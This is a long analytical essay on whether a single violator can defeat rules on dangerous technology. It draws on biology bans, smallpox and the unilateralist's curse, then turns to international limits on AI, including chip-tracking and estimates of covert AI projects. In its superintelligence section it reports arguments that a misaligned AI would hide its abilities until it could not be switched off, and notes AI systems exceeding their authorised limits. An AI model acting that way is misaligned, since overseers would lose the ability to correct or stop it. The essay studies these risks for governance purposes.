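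The rest of the inference is weaker. The counts don't show whether governments chose international inspectors because they were practical or because they were easier to resist. The analysis also came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge several problems. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge what a system can do rather than test for a banned substance. Those inspectors might earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while AI companies may pay senior engineers at least $500,000. Inspection procedures would also need constant revision, because AI changes much faster than chemical weapons do.

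### Technologies that nobody built, or that came late

People have also held back from technologies when no treaty required it. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes a wide range of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), which draws on a working list of about 160 possible cases. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most ended without a bomb.

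*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) concentrates on technologies that Grace thinks would have been valuable. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that she says kills 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace concludes that the economic pressure to develop a technology is often weaker than people assume. She also criticizes the habit of treating a rule as worthless unless it stops every dangerous project. Like the Perfect Compliance Fallacy, that habit is a mistake only where a single violation does limited damage.

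One objection to both collections is that many of these technologies lacked buyers or didn't work well. No military had much use for Teller's giant bomb. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and gave a short range. Project West Ford, which he counts as abandoned, put a belt of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, and communications satellites then made it unnecessary. Several of Grace's examples were adopted slowly rather than not at all, and nuclear power and genetically modified crops are used on a large scale. No strep A vaccine reached the market in the years after the trial ban ended, so the ban can't have been the only obstacle.

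Maas replies that the historical record is biased the other way. The weapons that states built are well known, while a cancelled one may barely be mentioned. Historians may then assume that it could never have worked, when officials had worried about the risks or about a treaty. He admits that motives are hard to establish, and that people sometimes did stop because they thought the technology would fail or cost too much.

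His reply is a good reason to think there are more cases of restraint than anyone has recorded. It can't show how often restraint succeeds, because that also requires a count of failures. With 160 successes, the success rate would be 80% if people had tried to restrain 200 technologies, but 9% if they had tried to restrain 1,760. Maas's and Grace's collections refute the claim that people build everything they can. But neither includes a count of failures, so the collections don't show how likely people are to stop any particular technology. Three cases from biology, in which scientists could do the work and some wanted to, are more informative than the length of either list.

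### The pause on recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that they might accidentally create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter, which had no legal force, asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other combined bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses.

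About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to end the pause for most experiments, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. These included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The group continued to rule out some of the riskiest work.

Nobody has documented a breach of the pause, so everyone may have complied, though no inspectors were checking. The pause was also easy to keep, because few laboratories had mastered the technique and researchers had to wait only about seven months. A scientist who ignored the letter would have gained little without publishing the results, and publishing them would have revealed the breach.

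Compliance slipped once the rules were permanent and money was involved. The US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded in 1976. The next year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing others to clone the insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that the agency had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The guidelines stayed in force after the violation, and the agency later relaxed them as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safe.

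### Human reproductive cloning

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned cloning to make a baby. There is still no binding worldwide treaty, because governments could not agree whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration against human cloning. The United States has no federal law specifically against cloning a baby.

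A few people have claimed to have cloned a human baby, but no such claim has been verified. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl in December 2002 but never allowed independent DNA tests.

The technical obstacles are serious. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. In 2018, Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the same method. They used 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy monkeys from fetal cells, and two monkeys cloned from adult cells died soon after birth. A doctor who tried this with people would probably cause many miscarriages and might produce a very sick child. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because American scientists had cloned human embryos for stem-cell research by 2013, and companies clone pet dogs for sale.

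Weak demand probably helps the rule against human cloning a great deal. Couples who want a genetically related child can usually turn to in vitro fertilization, and few people want a copy of themselves. Because cloning is also dangerous, the rule may be shallow in the sense used by Downs and colleagues. A successful cloning done in secret would also be hard to detect, because the child would look like any other, and proof would require comparing the child's DNA with that of the person cloned.

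### Heritable genome editing

Editing an embryo's genes attracts more interest, because it might prevent an inherited disease. The change is heritable, so the child can pass it on. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), by Françoise Baylis and colleagues, surveyed national policies. Of 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few of them with possible exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it.

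He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of the virus need to enter cells. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019. The medical case was poor, since clinics can already prevent a father's HIV from infecting the child by washing the sperm. He also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, so nobody knows whether the children are resistant.

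A journalist exposed the project in November 2018 after finding documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials. Several foreign scientists had known about it, and some had urged He not to go ahead, but none had stopped him. Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 forbade the procedure but carried no criminal penalty. Prosecutors instead charged him with practising medicine illegally, and a court found that he and his colleagues had forged ethics documents. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. In 2021, China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

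The punishment came too late to protect the three children, but others didn't rush to follow He's example. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness, but did not proceed after his country's health ministry called it premature. The direct harm from He's violation was limited to the families involved, and any inherited change can spread only through the children's descendants. The rule could therefore fail once and still prevent most of the harm.

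By 2025 the pressure on the rule came from companies. At least three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were working towards editing embryos. Preventive announced almost $30 million in funding, and its backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Preventive said it would first study whether the procedure could be safe. None of the three had announced a pregnancy by the end of that year. In May 2025, three organizations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium.

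Congress blocks the usual route to a clinical trial in the United States by forbidding the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications that involve edited embryos. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked at places with looser rules, including the United Arab Emirates. A company that moved to a country without a ban would break no law there, and only a new law in that country or a wider treaty would prohibit its work.

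## When a single violator is enough to defeat a rule

The damage one violation does depends on how the actions of many people or states combine to produce an outcome. He Jiankui broke the rule against editing embryos, but the rule still prevented most of the harm its supporters feared. In North Korea, a single working bomb was enough to defeat the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Four ways in which conduct adds up

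Economists study this as a problem of public goods, meaning benefits such as clean air that reach everyone, including people who didn't help provide them. They used to assume that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other possibilities. In a weakest-link problem, the smallest contribution determines the outcome. His example is a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along his own land, and the sea comes in over the lowest section. In a best-shot problem, the largest contribution determines the outcome, as when several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

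The economist Scott Barrett applied these distinctions to international problems in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) and in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). He added that some goods are provided either in full or not at all. A peacekeeping mission, for example, may fail entirely if it has only half the troops it needs.

Suppose that ten countries each promise ten units of effort, and that nine keep their promise while the tenth does nothing.

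| How conduct adds up | Example | Result with one country missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Cutting pollution | 90% of the planned cut |
| Threshold | Vaccination, if 80 units are enough | Complete success |
| Weakest link | Containing a pathogen | Failure |
| Best single effort | Deflecting an asteroid, if ten units are enough | Complete success |

The asteroid is the easiest of these problems. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* points out that a single country would have enough reason to pay for the whole mission, so the others wouldn't have to cooperate.

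Containing a new pathogen is much harder, because an outbreak that one government hides can reach every other country. Barrett gives the example of SARS, a severe respiratory disease. Chinese authorities kept the first outbreak secret, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. The secrecy didn't breach the international health rules of the time, which required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. But other countries could still contain the disease after it reached them. Their health workers isolated patients and traced their contacts, and by July 2003 they had stopped it, after about 8,000 known cases and nearly 800 deaths.

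Enforcing a ban on a very dangerous act is often a weakest-link problem. If any one of twenty laboratories could release a deadly virus, the public's safety depends on the least careful one. Littering is different because its harm is the sum of many small acts.

People cooperate better in weakest-link problems than one might expect. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. A resident who skimps on his stretch of sea wall exposes his own house to flooding too. But this incentive doesn't restrain someone who doesn't know about the danger, thinks it is imaginary, or wants the disaster to happen.

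### How smallpox disappeared without universal vaccination

Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against it in 1967 and declared it eradicated in 1980. No other human disease has been eradicated.

Vaccination can succeed without reaching everyone because it has a threshold. If each patient would infect R other people in a population without immunity, and a share v of the population is immune, each patient infects R(1 − v) people on average. An outbreak dies out if this number stays below 1, which means that

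v > 1 − 1/R.

Scientists often estimate R for smallpox at around 5, which gives an immunity threshold of 80%. Hundreds of millions of people could therefore stay unvaccinated without keeping the disease alive, as long as they were spread evenly through the population.

Unvaccinated people weren't spread evenly, so the vaccination threshold for stopping smallpox was only a rough guide. In crowded parts of India, the disease kept spreading even where officials had reported vaccinating more than 80% of people. In eastern Nigeria, where vaccine was scarce, health workers searched for patients and vaccinated the people around them, and they stopped the disease with about half the population vaccinated. The WHO campaign came to rely on this method. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia who fell ill in October 1977. He had avoided vaccination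 because he was afraid it would hurt. Health workers traced his contacts and vaccinated tens of thousands of people nearby, and nobody caught the disease from him.

Among countries, however, eradication was a weakest-link problem. Barrett explains that every country had to take part, because the virus could have spread again from any country where it survived. Every country did eventually get rid of smallpox, even though far from everyone was vaccinated. The preface to Barrett's chapter suggests that a pause in Sudan's civil war may have made eradication possible.

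No government had anything to gain from keeping smallpox at home, so the weakest link was much easier to fix. The countries that lagged mostly lacked money and staff, which others could supply. According to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, international donors gave $98 million and the countries where smallpox was endemic spent $200 million. The United States, the largest donor, recovers its contribution every 26 days through savings on vaccination and health care.

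But the end of smallpox also made the virus more useful as a weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating. The Soviet biological weapons programme kept preparing smallpox for war after 1980. The campaign had succeeded even though millions of people were never vaccinated, but a single government with a stock of the virus could have undone much of its work.

### The chance of at least one violator

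In a weakest-link problem, a regulator needs to know the chance that anyone at all will break the rule. Suppose that n actors decide independently and that each has a probability p of violating the rule during some period. The chance that all of them comply is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each actor independently has a 1% chance of violating a rule, the chance of at least one violation is 4.9% with five actors, 18% with 20 and over 99.9% with 1,000. To keep that chance to 5% among 1,000 actors, a regulator would have to reduce each actor's chance of violating the rule to about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

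Even very good enforcement isn't enough when the group is large. If an AI rule cut each actor's probability of violating it to 0.3%, the Danish evasion rate for income reported by third parties, the chance of at least one violation would still be 95% among 1,000 actors, compared with 1.5% among five. Upstream control therefore has an extra advantage in weakest-link problems, because it reduces the number of actors who must comply.

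The length of time matters as much as the number of actors. If five companies each have a 1% chance of violating a rule in a given year, the chance of at least one violation over ten years is 39%.

The formula assumes that the actors' decisions are unrelated, which is seldom true. Suppose that 1,000 actors all comply in nine years out of ten. In the remaining years, a shared problem, such as the collapse of the inspectorate, gives each actor a 10% chance of violating the rule. Each actor's average risk is still 1% a year, but the chance of at least one violation in a given year falls from over 99.9% to about 10%. The average number of violations is unchanged, because about a hundred actors violate the rule in each bad year. With five actors, the same correlation lowers the chance only from 4.9% to 4.1%.

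Correlation can also be negative, so that one actor's violation makes another's less likely. This raises the chance of at least one violation, but never above n × p, which is 5% for the five actors. Fear of rivals is a bigger danger in a small group. A company that suspects its competitors of cheating may decide to cheat first, and if they all think this way, p rises for everyone.

Actors also differ in how likely they are to violate a rule. Suppose that four companies each have a 0.1% chance of violating it and a fifth has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one violates it is 20.3%. Eliminating the risk from the four careful companies would reduce that only to 20%, while halving the fifth company's risk would reduce it to 10.4%. Inspectors who divided their effort equally among the five would waste most of it.

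### The unilateralist's curse

A violator need not be greedy or malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each member can act alone, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of what the act would do. If the act is harmful, the member most likely to go ahead is the one who most overestimates its benefits. That member's overestimate tends to be greater in larger groups.

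In Bostrom and colleagues' model, an act has a true value V, and each person's estimate of it is V plus a random error. Suppose V is −1, so the act is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the act for a good one. By the formula for many actors, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 50% in a group of four and 58% in a group of five. One of their examples is a group of twenty nations, each able to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper air. With the same numbers, the chance that at least one would do so is 97%.

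The chance that someone acts approaches 100% as the group grows, unless there is a limit to how wrong people can be. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that the chance is zero if nobody can make an error large enough to mistake the act for a good one. A rule-maker could try to create such a limit by publishing clear evidence of the danger.

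Australia's wild rabbits are a real example. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, importing a dozen or two for hunting. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or accept a group decision. If five people in the model vote on the act with a value of −1, the chance that at least three wrongly approve it is about 3%, compared with 58% when any one of them can go ahead. This result assumes that their errors are independent, but AI developers read the same research and hire from the same universities, so a majority could share the same mistake.

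Regulation is one way to replace separate decisions with a common one. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that national laws may only move the problem up to governments, since the country with the most favorable view of a technology will be the most likely to allow it. One example is the start-up Preventive's search for a country in which to edit embryos.

The same mathematics applies when one member of a group can block something good, as with a veto in the UN Security Council. A treaty that every signatory must ratify can also fail if even one does not. If a rule on AI needed every government's consent, one government that underestimated the danger could block it.

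Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to the principle of conformity, which is that, historically, people who acted alone have often done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds the examples of Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, and argues that punishment and the fear of disapproval already discourage people from acting alone. It concludes that warnings against doing so should rest on evidence of specific harms instead of a general preference for deference.

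Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and suggest that past societies may have been so conformist that the curse corrected an opposite bias. A commenter on the LessWrong post also points out that the model assumes people share the same goal, and Ellsberg and the officials who kept the war's history secret probably didn't. The objection is also weaker for acts that nobody can undo, because a society can learn from a dissident's mistake only if it survives the mistake.

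### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The unilateralist's curse explains why someone might do something dangerous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks what happens if technology makes such acts easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

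His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He gives this condition three features:

1. Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out acts that almost everyone opposes.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global problems of cooperation when vital national interests are at stake.
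3. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over ten years.

Bostrom imagines a nuclear bomb that needs only glass, metal and a battery instead of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. One person with one bomb could destroy only one city, but hundreds of people would probably do it, and the combined damage would endanger civilization. He also imagines a biological weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions in a single release. In that case one group could endanger civilization, which he thinks would probably last only a few years.

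Some of the other dangers he describes don't require a small group of fanatics. In one, powerful states have an incentive to strike first. In another, millions of people each do a little damage, as in a much worse version of global warming. A third is an accident that nobody foresaw.

Bostrom argues that the world would need far more effective policing and global governance to protect itself against every such technology, including constant surveillance in the case of weapons that anyone could make. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that critics often overlook this and treat his case for surveillance as unconditional.

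In a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that he has seen no data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also warns against designing general policy around very unlikely, extreme cases. His demand for data is reasonable, although a trend might give little warning of a technology that arrives suddenly. A related weakness of the hypothesis is that no number of harmless inventions could refute it, because it concerns some future level of technology.

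The proposed remedy is also risky, because a government able to watch everyone could crush its opponents and might then be impossible to remove. A surveillance state that lasted for centuries might be as bad as some of the disasters it was meant to prevent.

### The argument that one AI would be enough

The best-known argument that AI is a black ball is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies cannot choose or check the goals their AI systems acquire in training, so a careful company would be nearly as dangerous as a reckless one.

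If they are right about goals, or if someone deliberately used such a system to do harm, the argument that one AI built outside the rules would be enough is as follows:

1. **Capability lead.** The AI could become far more capable than the people and other AI systems that might oppose it.
2. **Speed.** It could do irreversible harm before anyone able to stop it responded.
3. **No adequate defence.** Nothing that people had prepared would keep the harm below a global catastrophe.
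4. **Conclusion.** One such AI could therefore cause a global catastrophe even if every other developer obeyed the rules.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the capability lead by noting that computers work much faster than brains, that a program can be copied in moments, and that an AI could help design a better one. On speed, they argue that a system with goals its makers would reject would have a reason to hide its abilities until nobody could switch it off. They use chess to illustrate why defences would fail. A beginner can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without knowing which moves will beat him, and people might be just as unable to foresee how a superintelligence would attack.

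The argument needs all three premises. A very capable AI that took years to do serious harm would give others time to shut it down, and a fast one might still fail against a good defence. If each premise had a 50% chance of being true and the three were independent, the chance that all of them held would be 12.5%. The actual chance would probably be higher, because a large enough lead would make both speed and the failure of defences more likely.

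Yudkowsky and Soares accept a version of the single-violator premise but, unlike the critic of regulation, they call for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. They would make it illegal to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and they think governments should be willing to destroy a secret data centre as a last resort. In the formula for many actors, the chip limit would reduce n and the threat of force would reduce p. The ban could still fail, but if one violation would kill everyone, even a modest reduction in its probability would matter a great deal.

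### Resistance and time to prepare

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject this view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. An AI might be brilliant at planning and still need money, equipment and access to computer networks, all of which people and institutions can withhold. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to give AI systems important powers slowly, after testing them on less important tasks. They also expect defenders to use AI. A bank, for example, can use it to look for weaknesses in its own software before criminals find them.

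For this reason they prefer resilience to a policy of keeping powerful AI in very few hands. They argue that such a policy creates single points of failure, because a society that relies on nobody else having a dangerous system may be helpless when somebody gets one. Rules could even increase a violator's lead if they stopped law-abiding companies from building AI systems to defend against the violator's. A limit on chips would increase that lead less, because it can slow the violator too.

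Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about slow adoption is less relevant to an AI that acts without permission, and some AI systems exceeded their authorised limits in 2026. Institutions are also better at resisting threats they recognise. If one AI system's lead were as large as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, older systems and human inspectors might be as little help as a second beginner in the chess game. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any one system could get that far ahead of everyone else.

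Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that advanced AI could make it much easier for terrorists to attack power grids or release new diseases, and that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people. But she opposes permanently restricting access to AI as the solution.

Her reason is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of AI capability falls quickly. A task that at first needs one of the world's best computing clusters can often run on a powerful gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. In the formula for many actors,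 this means that n, the number of people able to misuse an AI, keeps rising. If n grew from five to 1,000 and each person had a 1% chance of misusing the AI, the chance of an attack would rise from 4.9% to nearly 100%.

Toner would instead use the time between a capability's first appearance and its general spread, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During this period, governments could help power grid operators improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. They could also lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of dangerous models and forecasting new capabilities earlier. Toner accepts that someone will eventually have the technology and aims to reduce the harm that person can do. Health workers around the world limited the damage from SARS in a similar way, stopping the disease after one government had failed to contain it.

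She limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against an AI smarter than its makers. She adds that adaptation might also fail if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. She supports some controls on the most advanced systems, which still need huge numbers of chips. Her argument doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because an AI that took over as soon as someone built it would leave no buffer for adapting.

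Each position relies most on a different premise. Yudkowsky and Soares need the capability lead to be large, because a small lead would give them little reason to expect every defence to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor need an adequate defence to exist, which requires that no AI gets too far ahead of the institutions and other AI systems that could resist it. Toner's proposal requires the harmful capability to spread slowly enough for people to prepare.

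Evidence can partly test these premises. If rival developers usually match the best system within months, a large lead is less likely while they are all free to compete, but such rapid catching up would also shorten Toner's buffer. Tests of attack and defence can show whether current AI systems help defenders as much as attackers. If a violator secretly broke an international ban, the size of its lead would depend heavily on how many chips it had, and researchers have tried to estimate what such a project could achieve.

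## Models of a hidden AI project under an international limit

Inspectors can search a country for chips, which are physical objects that very few companies know how to make. Developers need thousands of them to build a frontier AI system. Such a system also depends on algorithms, data and skilled researchers, but these are all easy to move or hide.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies supply the most advanced processors. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them and dominates the step that packages them with memory. Three companies make the special memory, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Regulating these companies would be upstream control, with far fewer suppliers to regulate than the several hundred refineries that made petrol.

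Chips also need a lot of electricity. Researchers often count AI hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

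### A proposal to halt frontier development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted a treaty based on these facts. Its governance team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty measures a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, and sets these limits:

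- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need the coalition's approval, and inspectors check that they use only permitted methods.
- Smaller runs need no permission.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

Governments would locate existing chips, move them to monitored sites and track new ones from the factory. Companies could keep running today's AI systems, but research that advances towards superintelligence would be illegal. The halt might last for decades.

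The coalition would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out. It would respond to a violation first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues want every country covered because they estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by just the United States and China might gain a couple of years.

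The 10^24 limit is deliberately low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, used about four times as much. A single illegal run just over the limit would therefore produce nothing like a superintelligence. The violator would have to exceed the limit by much more, which would give the others time to find the project.

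Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that governments don't yet want it. They also say it's hard to predict how well the treaty would stop covert projects. Even without proof, leaders who feared that a rival was secretly building a superintelligence might abandon the treaty and build one themselves.

### How small a data centre can be and still be found

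Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems. Inspectors must prevent forbidden work on monitored chips, keep newly made chips from going unmonitored, and find existing chips that nobody declared.

They expect the first two to be solvable. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored data centre is doing, they can have its power cut off. If governments can't track new chips, they can stop the few factories that make them. Both remedies would be very expensive, but neither requires finding anything hidden.

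Undeclared chips are harder to find because accounting covers only what is declared. Nuclear accounting worked at Iraq's declared stores but missed its secret programme for the same reason. How hard the chips are to find depends on the size of the site. The last column of this table is a rough calculation that assumes each H100 performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second, about half its maximum.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | What distinguishes the site from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
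|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Very large power use and cooling plant | 6 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | 2 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Little, since hospitals and supermarkets have similar cooling units | 3 weeks |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Nothing | 8 months |

Satellites can find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but detection gets much worse below that size. Electricity records are also more useful for finding large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, few enough for investigators to work through. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

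A site far too small for satellites to detect could therefore exceed the MIRI limit within weeks. Even the 16 chips that anyone could legally keep would exceed it in about four years. Verification of this kind can't guarantee that everyone complies, but it can make it hard for a violator to assemble enough chips to go far beyond the limit.

The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because it relies on one public study, in which an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, especially with help from informers, but a government trying to hide a site would make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

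The number of missing chips also limits how large a hidden project could be. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It has traced only 15%, about 3 million, to particular buildings. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with access to sales records could locate many more. Koopmanschap and Barten think the owners of most of the 4.5 million chips not yet traced to a company could also be identified, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. No hidden project could use many more chips than that, and the missing chips probably belong to many different owners.

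If governments controlled all new chips, they would need to search for the old ones only once, because a covert project could never grow and its chips would gradually fail. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's police work, or what anyone would do after finding a hidden site. A violation can succeed long after inspectors discover it, as North Korea's did when it built a bomb.

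### Plan A and a project with a fraction of the world's chips

The central argument about cheating in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is that finding every chip matters less if the missing ones are too few to be useful. The scenario, written by a group of forecasters that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, presents their proposal, Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the chip supply in 2029 and move nearly all chips to data centres that both can inspect. AI development then continues under a capability limit, which the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts until 2040.

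Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial account by a contributor to the scenario, reports the estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and sales records should lead to the rest. At that rate, about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips would stay hidden.

The 98.5% is a forecast of what two determined governments could do. It is far above the 15% that Epoch AI has traced to buildings, partly because Plan A assumes inspections and access to company records. If a million chips stayed missing, as Koopmanschap and Barten think possible, the hidden share would be about 5%.

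A government that expected the deal could also start diverting chips in advance. The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), considers a competent Chinese effort that begins a year before the deal. It estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for later detection.

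In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. That is more than the 300,000 in the illustration because the world's stock grows tenfold by 2029 in the scenario. The forecasters think other governments would very probably discover such a project, but they are more confident that it would be slow.

Alexander reports that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting compute to a tenth makes this process six times slower. If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, a project with k times less compute takes longer by a factor of

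k^0.78.

A project with 1.5% of the compute has 67 times less, so progress that took everyone else one year would take it about 26 years. The forecasters' 80% interval for the slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute is 3.5 to 8 times, which gives a range of 10 to 45 years.

That range is consistent with "more than a decade", though only barely at the lower end. The estimate also extends a guess about a process nobody has observed. The AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

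Plan A and the MIRI treaty also differ in how much progress a hidden project would need to take the lead. The treaty would freeze legal AI at roughly its current level, so a covert project would need only modest progress to have the best system in the world. Under Plan A, legal systems would keep improving. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox, the scenario's creators said they thought a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that rules could leave law-abiding developers helpless against a violator.

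In exchange for this advantage, Plan A allows far more computing power to exist. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this computing power "dry tinder" because governments could quickly turn it to forbidden work if the deal collapsed. Scher and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own treaty, which lets countries keep their existing chips. They say that if governments scrapped the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

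Neither proposal is close to adoption. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it does happen, there is about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

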